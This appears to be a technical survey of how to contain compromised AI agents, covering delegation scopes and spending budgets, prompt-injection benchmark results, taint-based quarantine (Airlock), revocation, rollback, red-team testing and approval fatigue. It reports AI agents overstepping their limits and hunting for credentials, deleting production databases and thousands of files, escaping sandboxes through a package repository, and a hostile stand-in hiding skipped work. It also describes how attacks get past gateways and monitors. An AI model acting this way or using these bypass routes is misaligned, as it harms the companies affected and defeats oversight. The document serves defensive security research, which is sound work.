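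An attack success rate of zero can depend on different things in different defences. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a defence that removes tools the model predicts it won't need stopped every attack on a DeepSeek model, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without the defence. When Costa and colleagues tried the same defence with GPT-4o, 20 attacks succeeded. The zero for this defence depended on the model removing the right tools, whereas the zero for FIDES depends on correct labels and a working policy check.

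Later work tries to reduce how often users are asked to approve actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that a labelled system needs to ask a person only about actions that break the policy, so an agent can look for plans with few such actions. Prudentia, which *APPA* (2026) describes as building on FIDES, takes this approach by showing the model the labels and policies while it plans.

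### Narrowing permissions at each handover

*Bounded Agents* describes a model that tracks only which types of action the agents have taken in the current session, not individual pieces of data. Muruaga calls it the Agentic Principal Chain, which runs from a person through an orchestrator and its sub-agents to the tools. A signed record of the permissions passes along the chain, and only software outside the AI models can change that record.

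Each agent has a scope, S = (R, A, D, X):

- **R** is the set of resources it may use.
- **A** is the set of action types it may perform.
- **D** is the set of data classes it may handle.
- **X** is the set of pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session.

When one agent hands work to another, the software combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

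S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The combined scope keeps only the permissions found in both scopes (∩) and every prohibition found in either (∪). Combining scopes can therefore never add a permission or remove a prohibition.

Suppose the invoice company adds an orchestrator, the Coordinator, which starts the other agents. It may use the purchase orders, the supplier records and the bank account. The Payer's role covers the purchase orders, the bank account and the payroll file. After the Coordinator hands work to the Payer, the Payer can use only the purchase orders and the bank account, the two resources that both agents may use. The Payer is also bound by both agents' rules if the Coordinator's scope forbids reading supplier records and emailing outsiders in the same session, and the Payer's role forbids editing supplier records and making payments in the same session.

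The policy enforcement point keeps one history for the whole session. If the Matcher has read the supplier records, the Notifier can't email outsiders later in that session, so dividing the two actions between agents doesn't get around the rule.

Muruaga proves that this works if every harmful outcome requires at least one forbidden pair. To cause a harmful outcome, the agents would have to perform both actions in some forbidden pair, one after the other. When the second request arrived, the first action would already be in the history, so the enforcement point would refuse that request. Some leaks need three or more steps, no two of which form a forbidden pair, and for those the company can list forbidden sequences.

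The proof holds only if the list is complete, the enforcement point checks requests one at a time, and nobody changes the list during the session. The list is short, with three to nine pairs for each setting tested, but people have to think of every entry.

As with SEAgent, a rule against reading a stranger's email and making a payment in the same session would also block the genuine invoice payments. The company could declare at the start that a task needs both actions, but that takes the pair off the forbidden list. It could also run the Payer in a separate session, but the history doesn't carry over between sessions, and Muruaga acknowledges that the model allows an attack split across two sessions.

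### The delegation budget

Permissions say what an agent may do but not how much of it. The chain therefore also has a budget of six ceilings, B = (δ, β, ρ, σ, κ, cost):

- **δ:** how many times agents may pass authority on
- **β:** total blast radius
- **ρ:** irreversible effects
- **σ:** how sensitive the data may be
- **κ:** combining actions across different domains
- **cost:** computing cost

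Software sets these ceilings when the session starts. They can fall along the chain but never rise.

The second ceiling applies to the resources' damage scores, which range from 0 to 1 and which Muruaga writes as blast(r). By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard its effects are to reverse, and 20% on how sensitive its data is. In Muruaga's example, sending an outside email scores 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78.

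Muruaga defines the maximal blast radius of the agent at position *i* in the chain as

BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β(i) − used(i)}

In words, it is every resource that the agent has permission to use and whose score fits within its remaining budget. The monotonicity theorem states that this set never grows from one agent to the next:

BR(i) ⊆ BR(i − 1)

A parent agent can reach every resource its sub-agent can. The parent must have permission to use the resource, because the handover kept only shared permissions. The resource's score fits the sub-agent's remaining budget, and it also fits the parent's, because the parent's ceiling is at least as high and the amount it has already used is no larger. The same reasoning applies at every handover.

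### The invoice budget

The company can do the same calculation for payments in dollars. Suppose the Coordinator's ceiling is again $20,000, and each handover reduces the ceiling to 70% of the previous one, which is Muruaga's suggested default. The Coordinator starts the Payer, which starts a Retrier to resend failed payments. Earlier payments in the session have already used $6,000.

| Agent | Ceiling | Already used | Remaining | Can it pay $5,000? |
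|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | $20,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 | Yes |
| Payer | $14,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 | Yes |
| Retrier | $9,800 | $6,000 | $3,800 | No |

If the Payer spends $5,000 before it starts the Retrier, the amount used rises to $11,000. That is more than the Retrier's ceiling, so the Retrier can't spend anything.

Each new agent has to inherit the amount already used. Otherwise, if the Coordinator had spent $19,000, a new Payer could start from zero and spend $14,000 even though only $1,000 remained.

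The maximal blast radius lists every action that an agent's remaining budget could cover individually, even if it couldn't cover them all together. If the Payer has $8,000 left, its list includes a $5,000 payment and a $4,000 payment, but it can't make both. An architect estimating the worst total loss should use the remaining $8,000 rather than add up the listed payments.

This budget also covers only one session. If the company runs five sessions in a day, each with a $20,000 budget, the agents could spend $100,000, so the company still needs the rolling 24-hour cap on the bank account.

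Combining money and other risks in one score can cause a different problem. If each outside email uses 0.78, the Notifier would need a daily budget of 156 to send its 200 emails. On a scale where $20,000 equals 1, a $5,000 payment uses 0.25, so an agent with that budget and permission to pay could make 624 payments a day, worth $3.12 million. Counting dollars separately avoids this.

### Siblings can overspend together

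The theorem compares each agent with its own parent. It says nothing about the total that several sub-agents of the same parent can spend.

Suppose the Coordinator starts two Payers, one for domestic suppliers and one for foreign ones. Each has a ceiling of $14,000 and inherits the $6,000 already used, so it has $8,000 left. The theorem holds for both, since neither can spend more than the Coordinator's remaining $14,000. But together they can spend $16,000, which would bring the session's total to $22,000, over the $20,000 limit. If handovers didn't reduce the ceiling, each Payer would have $14,000 left and the total could reach $34,000.

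Muruaga defines the amount used along a single chain and doesn't require siblings to share a counter. An implementation could add a shared counter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

One solution is to divide the remaining money, giving each Payer $7,000. In general, an agent's own spending plus the budgets of all its sub-agents must not exceed its own budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule protects the overall limit. An agent with no sub-agents stays within its own budget. If each sub-agent and everything below it together spend no more than that sub-agent's budget, then the parent's total also stays within its budget, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the top agent.

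Dividing the money can hold up legitimate work. A domestic Payer with $9,000 of invoices would have to stop at $7,000, even if the foreign Payer had nothing to pay. The alternative is a single counter shared by all the agents. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can see, keeps one record for a whole family of tasks, so adding workers doesn't increase the allowance. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, combines the two methods by reserving each sub-agent's limit from its parent's remaining budget and also deducting every payment from the parent.

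Either method can fail if the software loses track of a payment. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes such a case. In invoice terms, suppose the company has a $10,000 budget and allows each of the two Payers to make one $5,000 payment. The foreign Payer makes its payment. The domestic Payer sends its request, but the reply gets lost. The Coordinator assumes the payment failed and reassigns the $5,000 to the foreign Payer, which spends it. Then the domestic Payer's payment goes through. The company has now paid $15,000, although no agent was compromised.

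Zhu and Wang solve this by counting an uncertain payment as spent until the payment service confirms what happened. They also show that some loss of flexibility is unavoidable. If the last $5,000 is available to two Payers that can't reach each other or a common counter, both might spend it.

The software that divides the budget is part of the trusted computing base, so a bug in it can undo the limit. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, let a parent agent increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative one. Guarantees that seem obvious can also be false. *L3M* (2026), a system with formally verified delegation, couldn't limit every sub-agent to the permissions originally stored for the first agent, because sub-agents also receive references to things their parents created later.

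### When several agents are compromised

Muruaga plans mainly for one compromised component. Muruaga covers the case of several in one sentence, stating that monotonicity still holds, that forbidden combinations are still blocked within each session, and that the remaining problem is coordination between sessions.

This is correct for each chain but leaves out the siblings' combined spending. If the two Payers run on the same model, one flaw could affect both, and the company would lose $16,000 instead of $8,000. The limits would matter most in this situation, so the worst-case calculation should use a shared counter or the sum of all the siblings' budgets.

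The theorem also covers only what an agent can do directly. The Reader's maximal blast radius contains no payments, but its false invoice could still lead the Payer to spend $8,000. A compromised sub-agent can also influence its orchestrator, which usually has wider permissions, by returning a false result.

### Testing with the attack already inside

Muruaga evaluated the model on 3,154 test instances. Most come from three public benchmarks: 1,054 from InjecAgent, 400 from Agent Security Bench and 1,558 from AgentDojo. The other 142 consist of 99 delegation chains and 43 variants of attacks that Muruaga designed. The AgentDojo instances include two overlapping groups, so there are fewer than 3,154 distinct cases.

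In the most useful test, Muruaga let an AgentDojo agent make its first legitimate tool call, then inserted the attacker's call directly, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted. The test covered 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack.

| Attacker's aim | Success with no defence | Success with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Send data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
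| Destroy data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulate records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Forbidden combinations accounted for most of the reduction in theft. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came from a separate check that compares each action with the task the user declared at the start.

Eighteen of the 609 attacks still succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task. If the user has asked for a calendar event, for example, the check allows a false event as well as the real one. The other four deleted files, which the check allowed because the list of forbidden combinations didn't include reading and then deleting. In InjecAgent, removing a single pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

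The limits also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo combinations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, task success fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved actions that met every other requirement. Success on banking tasks fell by 18.8 points in the first setting and 10.0 in the second. Success on travel tasks fell by 4.0 points in the first and barely changed in the second.

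The public benchmarks mostly test one agent at a time, so these results are better evidence about forbidden combinations than about delegation. The evidence on delegation comes from the 99 chains of two to eight handovers. All 99 gave the expected result, with 23 requests allowed and 76 refused. Muruaga wrote these cases, so they show that the software follows its own rules, not that it would withstand an inventive attacker. Muruaga also compared the model with Progent, which checks individual tool calls against handwritten rules. Both stopped every attack, with similar task success, so a company with only one agent may not need the more complex model.

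The limits did much worse against attacks that need only one permitted action. In InjecAgent's 510 cases of this kind, the success rate fell only from 100% to 60.4%. Muruaga treats these attacks as outside the model's purpose, because the model checks which type of action an agent takes and on what, but not the details of the request. Paying $5,000 for a false invoice needs only one permitted action, so the invoice company would still need its purchase-order check.

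## What can still be contained after a compromise is noticed?

A company that notices a compromise can still block harmful actions that haven't happened, but stopping the faulty agent may not be enough. Other agents may already have read its output, and they will act on it within their own permissions. If the Matcher has accepted a false invoice from the Reader, shutting down the Reader doesn't stop the Payer from paying it. A similar problem appeared in the INFA-Guard tests when infected agents kept running. The company has to find out where the bad output went before it can decide what to block.

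### Taint and provenance

Taint is a mark on anything derived from a bad output, and provenance is the record of which agent read what, and when. Once an alert identifies a bad output, software can follow this record forward and mark each agent that read the output and whatever that agent wrote afterwards. If the Matcher approved one invoice at 9:00 and read a false one at 9:05, the approval is not tainted, because it came before the false invoice was read.

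FIDES also labels data by its source, but it requires identifying untrusted sources in advance. Tracing after an alert works even when the bad output came from a trusted agent.

A record of what an agent read doesn't show what influenced it. In November, *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) introduced Airlock, a containment system that normally assumes everything delivered to an agent influenced it. As a result, Airlock can mark too much. When three coding assistants revised a document together, three pieces of outdated text led it to mark 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board.

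NeuroTaint, the auditing tool in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), is meant to identify actual influence after the event. On its own benchmark, it found 93.5% of the real information flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. That may be accurate enough for an investigation, but during an incident a single missed flow could let a payment through.

### How Airlock responds to an alert

Airlock arranges tasks in a tree and narrows permissions at each handover, as *Bounded Agents* does. A privileged program on each computer holds the device credentials, relays the agents' messages and carries out their external actions. It also logs each read, message and action, and a central controller combines the logs into a graph showing which work influenced which.

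After an alert, the controller traces the bad output forward through this graph, then uses one of two settings. Full quarantine pauses all tainted tasks, blocks their outgoing actions and holds everything they have written. The optimised cut looks for the least disruptive set of blocks that separates tainted work from protected actions, which tainted work must never cause. This setting lets a tainted agent keep working if no route leads from it to a protected action.

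### The cheapest set of cuts

Suppose the Matcher has read a false invoice but hasn't passed it on. One route leads from the Matcher through the Payer to the bank, and another leads through the Notifier to a supplier's inbox. The company measures the cost of each block by how many genuine jobs it would delay:

- Pausing the Matcher closes both routes and delays 10 jobs.
- Holding payments at the bank gateway closes the first route and delays 4.
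- Holding the Notifier's emails closes the second route and delays 3.

The minimum cut is the pair of holds, which delays 7 jobs. Either hold alone would leave a route open. If pausing the Matcher delayed only 5 jobs, pausing it would be the minimum cut instead.

Now suppose the false payment could leave in one second, but a command takes two seconds to reach the bank gateway, so holding payments there would be too late. Suppose also that every other block takes half a second and that pausing the Payer delays 6 jobs. The cut that works in time and delays the fewest jobs is to pause the Payer and hold the emails, which delays 9 jobs in total.

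Airlock therefore counts a block only if

current time + 0.05 seconds + command delay < earliest time the action could happen

The default command delay is 0.4 seconds, although commands to the busiest computer sometimes took more than two seconds. When Zhan and colleagues added a four-second delay, a version of Airlock that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs, while the normal version let none through. One run is little evidence, but it failed because, as expected, the controller had relied on a block that arrived too late.

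Finding the minimum cut can take a very long time when one block closes several unrelated routes. Airlock's blocks are mostly nested, since pausing a task closes every route that blocking its outgoing actions would close. A standard maximum-flow algorithm can therefore find the exact answer in well under a millisecond.

Because the agents keep running while the controller works, the controller may block more than necessary at first. It lifts the extra blocks only after every computer involved has confirmed its blocks and the relevant logs have arrived. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted work can cause a protected action after that point, provided that the alert identified the true source and every action goes through Airlock. In the main tests, Airlock typically reached this point 0.18 seconds after the alert.

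### A smart home with a bad schedule

In one experiment, a planning agent gave a household assistant a device schedule with a wrong entry, and the assistant's shared memory carried the error into later conversations. The assistant answered questions and controlled a desk lamp. A separate automation agent, which never read the schedule, controlled two other devices.

The late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, seven tainted lamp commands had typically run. Another 13 could still be prevented, the first of them due 7.6 seconds after the alert. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs.

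| Response | Tainted lamp commands | Answers affected by the bad schedule | Unrelated automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the source's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the source's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the source's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

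Rejecting the source's output achieved nothing because the assistant had already read the schedule. Stopping the team and full quarantine both protected the lamp but shut down the assistant. The optimised cut removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so the assistant kept answering. But none of these measures produced any correct answers after the late alert, because the error was already in the assistant's memory. The researchers had not classed answers as protected actions, but a company whose customers rely on the answers should do so.

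When the alert came early, the simplest response did best. It rejected the source's output before the assistant read it, which kept all 45 answers correct. Airlock averaged nine correct answers because its block arrived before the first read in only one of five runs.

The optimised cut was more useful in a second experiment, where language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar containing one false booking. Every model that read the booking accepted it, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Without containment, the agents carried out 135 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. Both Airlock settings prevented all of them. When the false booking entered through the top planning agent, full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering, while the optimised cut let it answer five of six questions correctly.

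Zhan and colleagues also ran workflows with seven agents. Across their late alerts, only 1 of 76 preventable actions had already been issued when the alert fired. The other 75 would have come from later work, so cancelling queued actions would not have stopped them.

Airlock was compared with the controls in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Cancelling only the faulty agent prevented further harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented it in all 42 but lost all the healthy work at risk. Both Airlock settings also prevented it in all 42, typically keeping 83% of that work with full quarantine and 100% with the optimised cut.

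A simpler version that chose blocks one at a time did as well as the optimised cut in the main comparison, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which agents read what. When tainted agents kept creating new tasks, the choice of setting mattered more. Full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work, and the optimised cut kept all of it.

### What the trace can miss

Airlock can't respond until something raises an alert. In most of the tests, the researchers triggered the alert themselves and identified the bad output. When the alert identified only a later symptom, Airlock and two simplified versions of it prevented further harm in 27 of 36 runs. All nine failures came from a workflow in which a bad plan had fed several branches, and tracing forward from one branch missed the others.

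Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or resource limits. They wouldn't catch a false invoice, because the agents handling it stay within both.

The log also has to cover every channel. In July, OpenAI's agents were communicating through the software repository, so a log of only their direct messages would have made them look isolated. Even a complete log is of little use if it arrives late. In a test with 63 agents, the central controller fell about a minute behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm. Airlock did report that it couldn't confirm containment.

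The tested agents did not adapt to evade Airlock, and its threat model excludes agents that do. The results therefore apply to bad data and malfunctioning agents, and are much weaker evidence about a capable agent that attacks the controls. The trusted computing base includes the logging programs, the controller and the software that carries their messages.

### Stopping work that is already under way

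An ordinary stop button may not stop every action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for running agents, and in all six, some actions could take effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout. In five, one action could wait for a person's approval while another in the same step went ahead, so rejecting the step would be too late to prevent the second action.

This occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models. It is probably rarer in everyday use, because the models made their changes one at a time on more natural customer-service tasks. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that holds each action until there is a decision on it. The gate blocked every failure found in the tests and added about a millisecond per change, but it works only if every action goes through it.

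Revoking a credential can leave work running too. The Payer may already have scheduled tonight's payment with the bank, which won't check the credential again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that queued messages, reservations and derived credentials can all outlast the original credential.

One protocol first stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the old authority. Each outside service then blocks late requests that depend on that authority, and the protocol accounts for messages still travelling between services. If a service can't show that it has finished, the protocol records the result as "indeterminate", and it never counts a timeout as success. In a small set of tests, a late action got through in all three runs without a block at the service and in none of the runs with one. The protocol also lets a shared agent continue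 work that someone else has separately authorised.

A stop must cover agents that start later as well, as the second round of message boards at OpenAI showed in July.

### What rollback can and can't restore

Rolling an agent back to an earlier checkpoint restores its memory but doesn't recover a payment the agent has already sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the general point that software can always remove text from an agent's context but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world.

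Restoring a checkpoint can also repeat an action. Suppose the Payer crashes after sending a payment, and the system restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The Payer tries again, but the model writes a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a second payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found duplicate actions in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of ten without one. The trials used simulated services and only one model. A used approval can also reappear in the agent's restored memory, so the service that accepts approvals needs its own record of which ones were used.

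*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the change. Even with good backups, a leaked customer list fails the last condition.

Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how hard their actions are to undo, and put 115 in the hardest class. These labels are a draft. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo. Their experiments showed that restoring a whole file can erase a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions avoided this when the edits were in separate paragraphs.

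When a company can't exactly undo an action, it may be able to compensate for it, for example by asking for a refund. Some systems record such a remedy for each action and run it during a rollback, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this works only if a remedy exists and succeeds. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined and that reversing outside effects was even rarer.

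### Giving the alert time to work

The loss after a compromise depends on how fast the agent does harm and how long a complete stop takes:

loss ≈ harm per minute × minutes until every stop takes effect

The time needed to stop a compromised system includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and getting the stop to every agent and service. Some agents work too fast for this. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds, and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes a user's report that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, it would have deleted nearly 4,800 files even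 if it had been completely stopped after ten seconds.

The Payer can make one $5,000 payment a second, so four payments would take it to its $20,000 cap within seconds. An alert is unlikely to save any of that money. If the gateway also required 15 minutes between payments, the fourth would leave after 45 minutes, and a complete stop after 20 minutes would limit the loss to $10,000. However, genuine payments would have to wait too.

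The company could instead hold each payment for 30 minutes before sending it. A complete stop within 30 minutes of the first false request would then prevent the whole loss. Cloud providers can also delay deletions. PocketOS's provider eventually recovered the data and, Tom's Hardware reports, then applied its 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases.

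## How is a claimed limit tested, and what does it cost?

Engineers test a claimed limit by computing what each identity could reach, replacing an agent with a hostile program, and repeatedly checking that important barriers still hold. Passing these tests is evidence about the attacks the testers tried, but a real attacker may try others. Limits also reduce what agents can do and take time, engineering work and human attention. Relying on human attention is a particular weakness, because people who have to approve many requests tend to miss most of the dangerous ones.

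### Computing what an identity can reach

Software finds everything an identity can reach in a permission graph by starting with the identity's own permissions and adding whatever each of them makes possible, until nothing new appears. From the Notifier's permission to send email, it would add the Reader, the Matcher, the Payer and finally the bank account.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts a tool for analysing company networks to trace how an attack could spread between agents. The architect enters facts, such as which agents exchange messages or share memory, and the tool applies rules about how an attack could move between them. In trials on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, it found multi-step paths that ended in leaked data or false information. The tool uses a database of known weaknesses in particular models. To find the worst case, an architect would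 need to assume that any agent can mislead the agents that read its output, whether or not its model has a known weakness.

A request can start under one person's identity and reach a resource under another's. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an employee who is allowed to use a company agent but has no access to certain sensitive cloud resources. The agent connects to those resources with the credentials of the colleague who built it, so the employee can reach them through the agent. Each setting looks reasonable by itself, and someone reviewing the employee's own permissions would find nothing wrong.

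Shamir works for SpecterOps, which sells the software that finds these paths. The software leaves out some relationships that it can't yet collect reliably, such as who shares a connection. Leaving them out makes the paths it reports more credible, but it also means an empty result doesn't prove that no path exists.

### Replacing an agent with a hostile stand-in

A graph is only as accurate as the settings it records, so testers also need to try the real system. They can replace an agent with a program that tries to do harm, giving the program the agent's credentials and message channels and leaving everything else in place. In a copy of the invoice system with a test bank account, the program replacing the Payer would try to exceed the $20,000 cap, pay an unknown supplier and edit the purchase orders.

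*Kaer* (2026) used this method on teams of agents, replacing the agent that reads files with a malicious version and keeping the task, the starting conditions and the rest of the system the same. *Kaer* chose that agent because every task used it, which made the results easier to compare. In most tests, the malicious agent used its replies to try to make the orchestrator add steps that the task didn't need. In one, it skipped its work and hid the fact.

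If testers use a stand-in for a compromised agent, the result doesn't depend on whether a model falls for a prompt injection. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) gives the adversary complete control of the agent for this reason, and argues that a defence that survives total compromise "is not made stronger by evidence that compromise is difficult". *TAMAS* (2025) uses a weaker stand-in, changing one agent's instructions but keeping its underlying model. The model might refuse those instructions or follow them badly, so a harmless outcome may not show that the limit works.

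A scripted stand-in tries only the actions its author thought of, so a skilled tester or a capable model should also try to exceed the limit with the same credentials. Tests of indirect reach need many runs, because a false invoice that the real Matcher rejects once might get through the next time.

Jarmak recommends testing that permitted actions go through as well as that forbidden ones are blocked. A gateway that refused every payment would pass a test that tried only forbidden payments. Jarmak also recommends checking that a rejection stops the action, since some review systems record the rejection but let the action go ahead.

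### Checking that barriers still hold

An update may remove a limit that worked last month. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study that lured AI attackers into a decoy system, the researchers checked their containment before each arm of the experiment. They confirmed that the language model was reachable only through a proxy, the intended target was reachable, outside hosts were not, and the system logged blocked attempts. Testing the connections that should work is important because a broken network would also make outside hosts unreachable.

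A company could run a similar check whenever it changes an agent, a credential or a network rule. But the check would cover only the routes the company tests. In July, a direct connection from one of OpenAI's sandboxes to the internet would probably have failed, but the route through the package repository stayed open.

Software can also compare a policy before and after a change. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule did not allow. AWS's software finds this by mathematical analysis, without sending any test orders.

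ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regular audits for unexpected changes in privileges. They also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably.

### Designing for a hostile worker

Some companies use AI agents to look for security flaws in other systems, and an attacker may control those systems. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-source tools of this kind, with any optional sandbox switched on. In ten of them, an attacker who controlled the target system could take over the operator's machine. Seven of those ten had a sandbox, and three had none.

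Pasquini and colleagues propose a design that treats the worker, meaning the environment where the agent's commands run, as malicious from the start:

- The worker holds no keys or other secrets and shares no folders with the software that controls it.
- The control software runs separately, on its own part of the network. It exchanges only commands, results and files with the worker, and treats everything that comes back as potentially hostile.
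- A proxy outside the worker limits which destinations it can contact, and the worker can't change the rules.
- Tools that need extra system privileges, such as a network scanner, run in their own containers. The agent can choose from a few approved options but can't run its own code there.

If all these barriers hold, someone who takes over the worker still can't reach the host. This claim is based on the design, since the tests covered the existing tools. Pasquini and colleagues accept that their design adds complexity and leaves some problems open. A compromised worker could still attack any destination the proxy allows. Memory kept between jobs could also bring a compromise back, and they know of no reliable automatic check for that.

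### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to break a limit and none succeeds. If each attempt had probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If the true rate were above the bound, the testers would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, all without a success, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

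The bound applies only to attacks sampled the same way as those in the test, and an adversary doesn't sample at random. Suppose one input in 100,000 gets past a gateway. Three hundred random trials would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time.

Repeated trials may also be less informative than their number suggests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation of auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.4%. But the test repeated 72 scenarios ten times each. If every repeat of a scenario had to end the same way, the test would amount to only 72 trials, and the bound would be 4.1%.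 The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, so an attacker who adapted them to the newer ones might do better.

A defence can have a low attack success rate and still leave open permissions that the test attacks never used. *Ajar* (2026) measures these permissions by counting the unnecessary actions that a defence would allow, giving more weight to the more harmful ones. It found that this figure cannot be inferred from the attack success rate or the share of tasks completed. The figure also varied between runs on identical input, so a company should measure it more than once.

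### What a proof assumes

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only while its assumptions hold. A proof of the $20,000 cap would assume that every payment goes through the gateway. If there were a forgotten second login to the bank, payments could exceed the cap even though the proof contained no mistake.

Published designs rely on similar assumptions. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine, is meant to withstand an attacker who fully controls the agent's model. But it assumes that a separate policy-writing model is uncompromised and that the tools behave as documented. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) treats the agent as the adversary but doesn't cover collusion between agents or tampering with the software supply chain. Its control layer has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, so a person could realistically review all of it. The design also stores digital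 fingerprints of the code and rules where the agent can't change them, so later tampering can be detected.

AWS similarly enforces its policies only on tool calls that go through its gateway. Testers can therefore make a proof more useful by attacking its assumptions, for example by looking for a way to pay that bypasses the gateway.

### How a stated limit goes wrong

The limits in this table failed, or could fail, for different reasons. The credential example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's log of agent misbehaviour.

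| What goes wrong | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten credential | After a login error, an agent searched settings and files for other keys | Search everything the agent can read for working credentials |
| Indirect path | An employee reaches cloud data through a colleague's agent | Compute reach in a permission graph |
| Changed or mistaken configuration | Anthropic's hacking tests had internet access that the prompt said they lacked | Check the barriers before each run |
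| Flaw in the trusted computing base | OpenAI's package repository let agents out of their sandboxes | Let a hostile stand-in attack the component |
| Approver who stops reading | Someone approves a dangerous command out of habit | Add a dangerous-looking request that does nothing |

Recovery plans can fail in the same ways. Jarmak points out that a recovery procedure can pass its test even if it relies on credentials whose compromise would also make the procedure unusable.

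### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic measured it with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

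The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. But in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. They reject 39% of its plans, which suggests they pay attention when they have something substantial to judge.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that participants who decided case by case approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission requests. In an initial sample of 94 participants, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did.

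Approval also fails in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and requests with unclear effects in 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A company therefore shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as evidence that a permission is safe.

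### Permissions that nobody needs

Removing unused permissions is a sensible first step because it reduces the damage a compromised agent can do and has little effect on the work. Many permissions seem to be unnecessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These figures cover conventional software and may also include some agents.

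Evidence about agents is more mixed. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, add-ons that teach agents particular tasks, and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590, or just under 10%. Users also grant broad permissions. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code.

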